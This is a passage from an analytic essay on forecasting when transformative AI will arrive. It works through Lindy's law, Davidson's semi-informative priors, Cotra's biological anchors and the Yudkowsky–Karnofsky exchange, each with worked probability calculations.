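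TNW also found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits Astra with the adapter's contribution. On the standard software, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and the adapter added another 37. OpenAI had already found in July that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With those settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

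The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the 99.9% score is evidence against the claim that current *systems* can't learn a new game, because the software is part of the system. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned the games into compact logical rules, which it tracked in its own shorthand. Memorised answers can't easily explain these findings.

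### Whether beating a test shows the ability

Kokotajlo has a low opinion of most such claims because of cases like these. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he compared deep learning to Godzilla, saying it had hit walls only by smashing through them. In 2020, Gwern went further and accused AI researchers of learning nothing from their failed predictions.

Critics reply that the models pass the tests without gaining the ability the tests were meant to measure, and some evidence supports this. Valmeekam and colleagues found that a preview of o1 solved about 98% of ordinary block-stacking problems, but only about 53% when they disguised the same problems with unfamiliar words. A system that had fully learned to plan should do equally well with either wording. The transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 combined familiar words in new ways, but failed when the answer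 had to be longer than those in its training. Answering LeCun's question about the table also doesn't show that a model could do a physical task such as clearing a table.

Marcus has made a related defence of his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the article was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. A year later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he claimed vindication, partly because companies had found that adding data and compute was not enough.

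Marcus may be right about pure scaling, but this matters less for a forecast than he suggests. Within about three years of his article, companies combined larger models with training to reason at length, and benchmark scores kept rising. The critics' reply is more persuasive when a model that passes a test fails a small variation of it. Even then, the next model may pass the variation, so a forecaster should check whether each new test takes as long to beat as the last. Models took about five years to do well on the first ARC-AGI test, but only about six months on the third.

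### Why the count is not a base rate

The estimate that ordinary improvement overcomes 30% to 70% of supposed limits is an unreliable basis for setting b, partly because people best remember the claims that failed most embarrassingly. Suppose critics made 100 claims and ordinary improvement overcame half of them. If people remember 40% of the claims that failed and 10% of those that held up, the record will contain 20 failed claims and 5 that held up. Ordinary improvement will seem to have overcome 80% of the supposed limits, although it overcame only half. Claims that hold up are easy to forget because researchers often abandon a design that hits a real limit, as Widrow did, and the critic gets little credit.

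Vague claims cause a different problem, because they never clearly fail. Marcus, for example, can keep pointing to errors as long as new models make them. Even the perceptron case is less settled than it looks, because Minsky and Papert asked whether anyone would find a "powerful convergence theorem" for multilayer networks, and backpropagation did not provide one. When asked about this around 1989, Minsky said nobody knew whether the new networks solved any difficult problems.

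The ten cases are also not independent. Several of the recent ones concern the same family of language models, and the same change in training overcame both the planning test and the first ARC-AGI test. Counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Claims from the past few years have had little time to prove durable, so we cannot yet distinguish a limit that will last for decades from one that will disappear within a year.

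### The Frankle and Rush wager

A forecaster can avoid some of these biases by using claims that someone wrote down in advance with a date for settling them. For example, Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, a fellow machine-learning researcher, that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked language tasks. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

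Forecasters have increasingly favoured Frankle. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, a question based on the bet, was posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2024. The forecast probability of "yes" was 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% in October 2025, when there were 19 forecasters. The probability was much lower on Manifold's play-money market, at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

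Part of the disagreement may be about wording. One Manifold user asked about models such as Jamba, which combine transformer layers with state-space layers, and a strict judge might not count them as "Transformer-like". In early December 2026, Zvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. With the deadline only weeks away at that point, a rival design would need to be leading already for Rush to win outright.

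The result should barely change b either way. If Frankle wins, nobody will have found a better architecture for language benchmarks, but that could be because transformers are sufficient or because everyone is stuck. If Rush wins, it might only be because a cheaper design took over. One Manifold trader gave up betting against transformers because they had come to expect researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That reason is more useful evidence than the result, and it fits the record, in which new training methods overcame five of the ten limits and a new architecture overcame only one.

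In the worked example, the forecaster had put the chance that ordinary improvement won't supply on-the-job learning at 75%. Read generously to the critics, the record suggests 70%, and read generously to the optimists, 30%. Since memory favours the optimists, the forecaster stays towards the upper end and chooses 60%:

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.252

(0.748 × 0.80) + (0.252 × 0.40) = 0.699

The ten-year forecast rises from about 67% to 70%. Even reducing the figure to 30% would have raised the forecast to only about 75%, because b was already fairly low.

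## Estimating how long a missing idea takes to arrive

The forecaster has revised b several times but has kept F_barrier, the chance of transformative AI within ten years if there is a barrier, at 0.40 without justifying it. Justifying that number requires a delay distribution, which gives, for each year, the probability that someone has found the missing idea and put it to use by then. Because nobody can extrapolate the progress of an idea that doesn't exist yet, forecasters reason from how long it has been since the last big idea, how hard the next one looked at the start, or how many they think are left.

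### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will last about as long again. He applies it to the wait for the next big idea in AI. If the last comparable idea came a years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is:

P(idea within t years) = t / (t + a)

This assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two ideas. Let f be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The whole gap then lasts a/f years. Less than t years remain if f is greater than a/(a + t), and the chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(t + a).

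If the last idea of a given size came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is 50% when t = a and 25% when t = a/3. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years ago, and modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. That gives a 25% chance of another idea as big as the transformer within 3 years, and of one as big as deep learning within 5.3 years, which he rounds to 5. He points out that people who think LLMs will be enough for AGI expect it in about the same time.

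He emphasises the early dates because he is arguing against people who treat AGI as too distant to worry about, but a forecaster also needs the late dates. With a = 9, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

| Last comparable idea | a | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
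| Training models to reason at length, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 80% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 47% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 33% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 12% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on which past idea the missing one resembles. Alexander compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree and asks which ancestor AGI would share with today's LLMs. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. As he reads LeCun, the first AGI could come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which suggests a = 9. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests a = 16. Only someone who thinks nearly everything since the first multi-layer networks has been a wrong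 turn should use a = 59.

There is also a case for a = 2. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Abram Demski, in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, counted reasoning as the second big change of method in about two years, after the training on human ratings that produced ChatGPT in 2022. In his account, each change raised the limit on how good a model's output can be. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checkable answers removes even that limit wherever a program can do the checking.

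But if ideas of this size arrive every two years, the trend forecast already includes them as part of the usual pace of improvement. Someone who thinks the missing idea is no bigger than reasoning training should therefore lower b, because such an idea is hardly a barrier. Raising F_barrier as well would count the same consideration twice. Likewise, critics who describe the missing idea as a modest addition, to show how plausible it is that LLMs need it, can't then treat it as a revolution when estimating the delay.

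A forecaster who is unsure about *a* should average the chances in the last column of the table, not the values of *a*. With a probability of 60% on the transformer, 30% on deep learning and 10% on the multi-layer perceptron, the chance of finding the idea within eight years is 39%.

### Deriving the 0.40

The forecaster in the example settles on a = 9. A new idea is no use until someone has built it into a large system, so they set aside two of the ten years for scaling up, which leaves eight for the search:

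8 / (8 + 9) = 0.47

They then allow an 85% chance that transformative AI follows in time, since chips or money could still run short:

0.47 × 0.85 = 0.40

The 85% is invented, like the other figures in the example. It is slightly higher than the 80% in the trend case, on the assumption that the new idea would speed up progress as well as remove the barrier. Using 80% instead would lower F_barrier only to 0.38.

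The two years allowed for scaling up matter more. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says companies spent most of that time scaling up and already have the computing power. If scaling up took five years again, only five years would be left for the search, and F_barrier would be 5/14 × 0.85, or 0.30.

He also thinks the search itself could be short. In his view, AI companies have little reason to risk a new approach while larger LLMs keep getting better. If those gains stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would resume where it left off. Demski had similarly concluded from OpenAI's first reasoning model that leading companies are willing to change their methods when returns diminish.

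If Alexander is right, the missing idea may already exist in some neglected paper, and most of the delay would come from scaling it up. The history of the perceptron is a reason to doubt this, since backpropagation took about fifteen years to spread after Werbos found it. Companies today have far more researchers and money, so they would probably notice a working idea sooner, though possibly none of their existing proposals works.

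For year 25 in the example, with 23 years of searching and a 95% chance that transformative AI follows, the formula gives 0.68. The earlier table had 0.75, which would require searching at about one and a half times the rate used in the formula.

### Allowing for how hard the idea looked at the start

Someone who applied Lindy's law in 2018, one year after the transformer, would have given a 50% chance of an equally important idea within a year and an 89% chance by 2026. Both figures look far too high, because anyone could have guessed in 2018 that such ideas are rare. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) makes the same point with the example of a month-old building, which we should expect to last much longer than another month because most buildings do.

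He traces the mistake to Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. By 2020, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years without success, so dividing successes by attempts would give a chance of zero. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Laplace's rule avoids this by adding two imaginary attempts, one successful and one not. The chance for the next year becomes 1/66. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, and 91% within the first ten.

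Davidson replaces that 50% with a starting value based on how hard the task looked before anyone tried it:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

In Davidson's model, the number of "virtual successes", v, controls how much each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. After 100 failures, the next attempt has a 1 in 200 chance if v = 1 and a 1 in 110 chance if v = 10. A high v suits a forecaster who was already confident about how hard the problem was. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 for AGI.

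With v = 1, the yearly chances combine into a simple formula for the next t years:

P(success within t years) = t / (t + n + N − 1)

This is Lindy's law with N − 1 added to the denominator, where N − 1 is the median wait a forecaster would have predicted before the search began.

To apply this to the example, suppose that in 2017 the forecaster would have expected the next idea as big as the transformer to take about ten years, so that N = 11. They would have given it a 1 in 11 chance of arriving in the first year. After nine years without it, the chance for the next year has fallen to 1 in 20. The chance of finding it within eight years is:

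8 / (8 + 9 + 10) = 0.30

Multiplying by 0.85 gives an F_barrier of 0.25 instead of 0.40. Davidson accepts Lindy-style reasoning when a wait has already lasted much longer than people first expected, because the starting guess matters little by then. A nine-year wait for something expected to take ten years doesn't meet that condition.

#### Choosing the starting value

Davidson wanted a distribution for AGI as a whole and chose N = 300. He looked at eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to adjust for having picked successes. He also considered how often transformative technologies appear, and data on well-known mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He called all these arguments fairly weak. Counting calendar years, N = 300 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. N =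 100 would give 8.9%, and N = 1,000 would give 1.5%.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the approach useless, objecting that there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI and no sensible way to give one a probability. Davidson's framework can work without literal trials, because a forecaster can treat N − 1 as the wait they would have expected, but they still need a basis for that expectation.

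For a single idea, the spacing of earlier ideas is one possible source. Alexander's list goes straight from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. It leaves out backpropagation (1986) and the LSTM (1997), both of which overcame limits that critics had identified. With those two included, there were four gaps between 1967 and 2017, averaging 12.5 years. If ideas arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of one within eight years is:

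1 − e^(−8/12.5) = 0.47

This matches the result from Lindy's law only by coincidence. Without the two additions, the average gap is 25 years and the chance is 27%. The two methods also give different chances of waiting more than 50 years: 15% under Lindy's law with a = 9, and about 2% under a constant rate of one idea every 12.5 years.

#### What Davidson's own forecast is good for

After combining several versions of his model, Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036. He was estimating what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Even a pessimist has reason not to use this figure as F_barrier, because it leaves out what current systems can do, and a forecaster who is sure there is a barrier still knows a great deal about that.

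His result is more useful against the argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed to build it for so long. Those failures alone never lowered his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. He got lower figures by assuming at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and someone who assumes this learns very little from the first 64 years of failure.

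### Counting the insights that remain

The Median Group, a research group, built a model around the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. It assumed that they find insights at a steady rate, which it estimated from discoveries since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM. Under that assumption, if researchers have found a share f of what they need in the 81 years since 1945, the time left is:

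years left = 81 × (1 − f) / f

| Share already found | Years left |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 50% | 81 |

At a steady rate, researchers can finish within eight years only if they already have at least 91% of the insights. A forecaster who accepts both the steady rate and the 47% from Lindy's law is therefore 47% confident that researchers already have that many. That may be reasonable for someone who thinks AI lacks only continual learning, but it would be very optimistic for someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's view of how little researchers understand.

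If every share from 0 to 100% were equally likely, the chance of finishing within eight years would be 8/(8 + 81), or 9%. This is Lindy's law again, with a = 81 because the forecaster is now waiting for the whole project to end instead of for the next big idea.

The Median Group's model lets users enter their own guesses about the share or choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that very many insights are still missing. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Epoch's staff found the model unconvincing and gave it a weight of only 0.03. Its figures are poor evidence about F_barrier because they depend so heavily on the guess about the share. The table is still useful for making a critic's position explicit. A forecaster can ask someone who says that AI needs "several more breakthroughs"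 how many breakthroughs researchers have already made and how long those took.

Epoch also questioned whether the rate is steady. Researchers may have found the easiest insights first, in which case the remaining ones will take longer, or growing investment may speed up the search.

### Whether more researchers shorten the wait

Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about the same as ideas get harder to find and fields gain researchers. Since AI has gained researchers unusually quickly, he expects the next idea to arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts and treats the law as an upper limit on the wait. Davidson thinks this kind of reasoning usually underestimates the wait. They disagree because Alexander is correcting for growth in research, while Davidson is correcting for the initial difficulty of the task.

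Correcting for growth in the number of researchers could raise the estimate substantially. According to Davidson's preferred source, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. If the number of researchers has grown at that rate since 2017 and continues to, they will do about 2.1 times as much work in the next eight years as in the past nine. Measuring the wait in researcher-years instead of calendar years would then raise the chance of finding the idea from 0.47 to 0.68, and F_barrier from 0.40 to 0.58.

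That calculation assumes that each extra year of one person's work is as likely to produce the idea as the last. Davidson rejects this because, if research kept growing exponentially and failed for a thousand years, the forecaster would still be just as confident of success the following year. He prefers to treat each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. If research grows at a steady rate, every year then contains the same number of attempts, and the chance in the example goes back to 0.47.

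On this view, growth shortens the wait only if it is faster than in the cases behind the original estimate. Davidson based his estimate for AGI on other fields of science, so he took growth of 4.3% a year, the average for American research, as normal. Allowing for AI's 11% raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%. The same adjustment is less justified for a wait that began in 2017, because AI research has been growing fast throughout. Growth would have to accelerate to shorten that wait, as it might if AI took over part of the search. If hiring slowed, the wait would get longer.

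A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that if the number of people thinking about AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them will live near the end, so a typical one should expect to wait only until the number doubles. At 11% growth a year, that takes about 6.6 years. But people in any growing field can reason this way at any time. Someone who assumed the same growth rate in 1970 would have expected AGI by about 1977.

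### When more than one idea is missing

So far the forecaster has assumed that one new idea is enough. If AI needs two independent ideas of the same size, and researchers look for both at once, both have to arrive within eight years:

0.47 × 0.47 × 0.85 = 0.19

The real figure is probably between 0.19 and 0.40, because the ideas are unlikely to be independent. More researchers or cheaper chips would help with both, and one idea might turn out to contain much of the other. Davidson built a version of his model with several independent parts and warned that the independence assumption is aggressive. In that version, solving 997 of 1,000 parts would not raise the estimated chance of solving the last three. With three parts still unsolved after 64 years, the probability of AGI by 2036 was only 0.8%, compared with 20% for one part, even with Laplace's generous starting value for each.

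The wait is longer if researchers can't start looking for the second idea until they have the first. It is longer still if they spend two years scaling up the first idea before discovering that something else is missing, since they then have to scale up again. The last column of the table uses the forecaster's current b of 0.252.

| What is missing | Chance of finding it in time | F_barrier | Ten-year forecast |
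|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 0.47 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Two independent ideas, sought at the same time | 0.22 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Two, sought one after the other | 0.16 | 0.13 | 63% |
| Two, with the second need discovered after scaling up the first | 0.11 | 0.09 | 62% |

Benson-Tilsen thinks there are far more than two. In his debate with Demski, he argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search with detailed feedback on how well each design worked, and that people have found only a few, not very impressive ones. A forecast depends on how many are left. If AI needed many ideas but researchers might already have most of them, the next decade could look more promising. Davidson found that splitting AGI into two independent parts, while keeping the same chance of success in the first hundred years, raised the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to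 5.4%. With two parts to solve, success in the early years is less likely, so more of the probability falls in the years still to come.

#### Obstacles nobody has named

At a live discussion between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an attendee named Mateusz gave a more general argument for long timelines, which Demski later wrote up. Mateusz compared it to a familiar exchange about AI safety, in which a pessimist keeps naming dangers and an optimist keeps suggesting fixes, until the pessimist points out that the next danger may be one nobody has thought of. Similarly, Demski can suggest a way around each weakness of LLMs that Benson-Tilsen names, but should eventually expect weaknesses that nobody has described. Mateusz concluded that a confident forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon requires a systematic understanding of intelligence, because fixing known problems one by one would not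 be enough.

Demski wasn't sure this was Benson-Tilsen's view, since Benson-Tilsen may have one large shortcoming in mind rather than a series of small ones. But Demski thought the argument plausible enough to answer. He replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, so they don't need to understand every obstacle in advance, whereas safety researchers may get only one chance, because the first problem they miss in a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. He added that AI might take over the search before people had dealt with all the obstacles.

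The reply about retries is a good answer to the claim that researchers need a complete theory first, but it doesn't show that they will finish soon, because every retry takes time. If each hidden obstacle takes only a few months to fix, the delay will hardly affect a ten-year forecast. If fixing one takes another idea as big as the transformer, F_barrier falls to 0.09, as in the last row of the table. Mateusz's argument gives no reason to expect one size of obstacle over the other. Past claims offer some guidance, since new training methods or larger models overcame many supposed limits within a few years, but that record includes only limits that someone had named.

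Unnamed obstacles also affect b, and this could matter more. The forecaster reached 0.252 by considering only whether AI must learn on the job. Even if it needn't, or if ordinary improvement supplies that ability, something else might block progress. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 15% chance:

b = 1 − (0.748 × 0.85) = 0.364

(0.636 × 0.80) + (0.364 × 0.40) = 0.654

The ten-year forecast would fall from about 70% to 65%, the same drop as when the named barrier requires two independent ideas instead of one. The 15% is very hard to estimate because critics can't describe the obstacle and forecasters can't test it. The rest of the example therefore includes only the named barrier, with b = 0.252 and F_barrier = 0.40.

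## Weighing a missing property against compute trends

So far the forecaster has left F_trend, the chance of transformative AI within ten years if there is no barrier, at 0.80. Trend forecasts like this usually depend on growth in effective compute, so a missing property could change F_trend too if developers can make up for it by using more compute. The best-known attempt to forecast AI from a compute requirement shows how this could work and how it can go wrong.

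### From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain, which does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need ten times as many, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, and a network with more weights needs more training examples:

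training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The "seconds per example" are the time a model has to act, at human speed, before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word this is about a second, but for planning a research project it could be years. Cotra was more uncertain about this number than about any other, so she considered several versions. She also included estimates based on the human genome, on one human lifetime and on the whole of animal evolution. The weights in the table come from her report, and the rough medians from the report and Epoch AI's 2022 summary of it:

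| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity in one human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
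| All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More | 10% |

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra projected how much money developers would spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how much better algorithms would reduce the requirement. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The most heavily weighted row in the table needs 300 billion times as many, which would take about 21 years at that rate:

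ln(3 × 10¹¹) / ln(3.6) = 20.6

This simple calculation gives 2041. Cotra's median was about 2050, partly because she expected growth to slow as spending, chip prices and algorithms approached their limits.

### How the model treats undiscovered ideas

Most new ideas enter Cotra's model as steady progress in algorithms. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two or three years, up to a limit. She treated breakthroughs separately, as ideas that would make an impossibly expensive task feasible. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she said that in her model the 10% chance that nothing in the table is enough falls gradually to 3% by 2100, with the difference spread across the other rows. Under the harsher rule in her report, a requirement above the evolution estimate rules out transformative AI for the rest of the century.

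Breakthroughs made little difference to her forecast. When she held the 10% constant during the interview, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 fell from about 80% to 70%, and the chances for earlier dates changed little. When she instead removed steady algorithmic progress, the chance by 2100 fell to 60%, and the chance by 2036 fell from 20% to 12%.

Cotra thought 25% was defensible for the last row, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50%. One of her reasons was that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took less compute than animal brains used in one second of evolution. If developers needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

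Cotra's 10% can't serve as the forecaster's b, because it covers only requirements beyond the compute of all animal evolution. A property that would take 10⁴⁰ operations to produce falls within her table, even though no developer could pay for it any time soon. Someone who thinks AI needs a breakthrough has to change the weights as well. Cotra told Filan that if a person sees only a 10% chance that any amount of compute in her range would be enough, their chance of transformative AI this century can't exceed 10% under her model.

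### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this kind of calculation can't work because AGI will probably come from a method that nobody knows yet. Cotra had estimated how many weights a model needs and how many examples it takes to set them, but the first successful design might not have those properties. It might have an important part that isn't a neural network. Yudkowsky also doubted that the brute-force route would work, and expected a scaled-up GPT model to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

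Critics of LLMs use similar reasoning to argue for later dates, but Yudkowsky used it to argue for earlier ones. As Alexander explains, Yudkowsky thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, someone would find a better method first. Suppose deep learning has a 47% chance of producing transformative AI by 2050, as in Cotra's model, and an unknown method has an independent 30% chance, to use an invented figure. The chance that at least one succeeds is higher than either:

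1 − (0.53 × 0.70) = 0.63

If deep learning can't succeed at all, only the 30% is left. A new method therefore makes AI later only if it replaces a route that would otherwise have failed or taken longer. Showing that a better method probably exists isn't enough to justify forecasting a delay.

Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed AGI would come from modern deep learning. Her estimate works as a soft upper bound on the date, he argued, because by the time developers can afford one route to AGI, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. That holds only if the expensive route would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would.

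Karnofsky also thought it was overconfident to expect a new approach to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that AI research had changed direction more often in the past because it was making less progress.

### What the 2026 review found

Alexander's review uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Davidson's update of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data and projections. The compute figure in the first column is what the other two expected figures imply:

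| Yearly growth | Expected | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

About three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved roughly every 16 months and efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra reduced that rate because researchers can measure and improve results on an image-recognition test, but nobody could yet do that for a transformative model.

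According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, with much of the possible improvement already made, while advancing the best AI systems was a hard one. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

With 10.7-fold growth, the simple calculation above gives 2031 instead of 2041, close to the 2030 that Davidson's model gives with the newer figures. One poor estimate caused most of the error, and Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned that she should have used distributions instead of single values for algorithmic progress and compute prices. Anyone who estimates how much compute a missing property would require can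 make the same mistake.

#### No new paradigm so far

Alexander also concludes that nothing like the change Yudkowsky expected had happened by 2026. He finds only two sharp bends in the trends. Training runs started to grow faster around 2010, before Cotra's report, and METR's time horizons started to grow faster around 2024, when companies began letting models reason at length. He considers the second change interesting but too small to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

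Other people could reasonably classify it differently. Cotra's model didn't track time horizons, so a change that made models much better at long tasks might not appear in her numbers. Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT models also hasn't had a clean test. Progress continued past GPT-4, but companies changed how they trained and ran their models instead of only making them larger.

The six years since Cotra's report are good evidence that developers can make a great deal of progress without replacing deep learning. They say less about whether deep learning can produce transformative AI. Nobody has built such an AI, so nobody has tested the requirements in Cotra's table, and a barrier might have little effect on the trends until systems come close to it. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave a barrier a 30% chance. They thought steady progress to 2026 was 90% likely without a barrier and 60% likely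 with one. After seeing that progress, they should lower the chance of a barrier to 22%:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.22

Someone who thought a barrier would not affect progress until the 2030s shouldn't lower b at all. The forecaster in the worked example has already lowered b because of how earlier claims turned out, so they shouldn't lower it by the full amount again for the same progress.

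### Pricing a property in effective compute

If extra compute can make up for a missing property, a forecaster can ask how much it would take. The delay is the time needed for effective compute to grow by that factor:

years of delay = ln(factor) / ln(yearly growth)

| Extra effective compute needed | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
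| 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 1 million times | 5.8 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 trillion times | 11.7 years | 21.6 years |

Cotra expected effective compute to grow at the 3.6-fold rate, which is also the later figure for compute alone. It is therefore the right rate for a forecaster who thinks compute will keep growing as it has but better algorithms will do nothing to make up for the missing property. Using the 10.7-fold rate means assuming that better algorithms will help with this property as much as they help with everything else.

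Cotra's table already includes a compute estimate for something close to learning on the job. She noted that the models of 2020 didn't clearly show an ability to learn new skills quickly, but thought they might be too small. If transformative AI needs that ability, and developers can instil it only by training on examples that each last months, the compute required rises from about 10³¹ operations to about 10³⁸. This ten-million-fold increase means a delay of 6.8 years at the faster rate and 12.6 at the slower one. Cotra thought developers could probably avoid much of the increase, for example by rewarding a model for intermediate steps.

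Forecasters can also use a measured shortfall to estimate how much compute would make up for a missing property. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, training it on that much experience takes about 1,000 times as much compute as training it on the amount a person needs. This works only if the experience exists. More chips won't help a developer who can't get records of how a company's staff do their work, and Cotra named data and training environments as possible bottlenecks.

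#### When compute can't buy the property

Some missing properties may be impossible to replace with any feasible amount of compute. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post about Cotra's report, Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist who says that people could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it. Better designs would then count as more efficient ships. A long enough ship would reach space in theory, but knowing the length required wouldn't help anyone predict when the first rocket will fly.

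A forecaster can check whether an estimate of the extra compute needed is realistic by looking at how an ability changes across models of different sizes trained in the same way. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the failure rate, and transformative AI needs one-eighth of today's rate. Compute must then increase tenfold three times, or by a factor of 1,000. If the failure rate stops falling as models get larger, no increase in compute will be enough, and the possibility belongs in b instead of F_trend.

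Time estimates for very large increases in compute are also less reliable because compute can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. Cotra assumed that spending on one training run would level off at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once it does, compute can grow only through cheaper chips and longer training runs. The table's figure of 11.7 years for a trillionfold increase is therefore almost certainly too low.

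### Charging for the same idea twice

A forecaster who extends the trend in algorithmic efficiency assumes that researchers will keep having new ideas. At 3.0-fold growth a year, ten years of progress make algorithms about 59,000 times as efficient. A single idea that made them 1,000 times as efficient would equal 6.3 years of that progress. If the forecaster counts the full 59,000-fold gain and then adds a delay while researchers look for the idea, they may be counting the search time twice.

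Alexander argued in his 2022 post that working out how to build AGI could mean finding ways to do with less compute what is already possible with an enormous amount. Cotra's model includes this as algorithmic progress. He was responding to the objection that researchers don't yet know how to build AGI and will need time to work it out.

Whether the extra delay is fair depends on where past gains came from. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure is a total and doesn't show how much each innovation contributed, but Patel and Han compared pretraining from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better architectures. If that is right, forecasters can extend much of the trend without assuming another invention like the transformer, and a separate delay for a new architecture is mostly fair. A delay would be much less fair for a better way of filtering or generating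 data, because the trend already includes many of those.

If most of the gains came from a few large ideas, extending the trend assumes that similar ideas will keep arriving at the same rate. A forecaster who doubts this should use a slower rate of algorithmic progress instead of keeping the fast rate and adding a delay.

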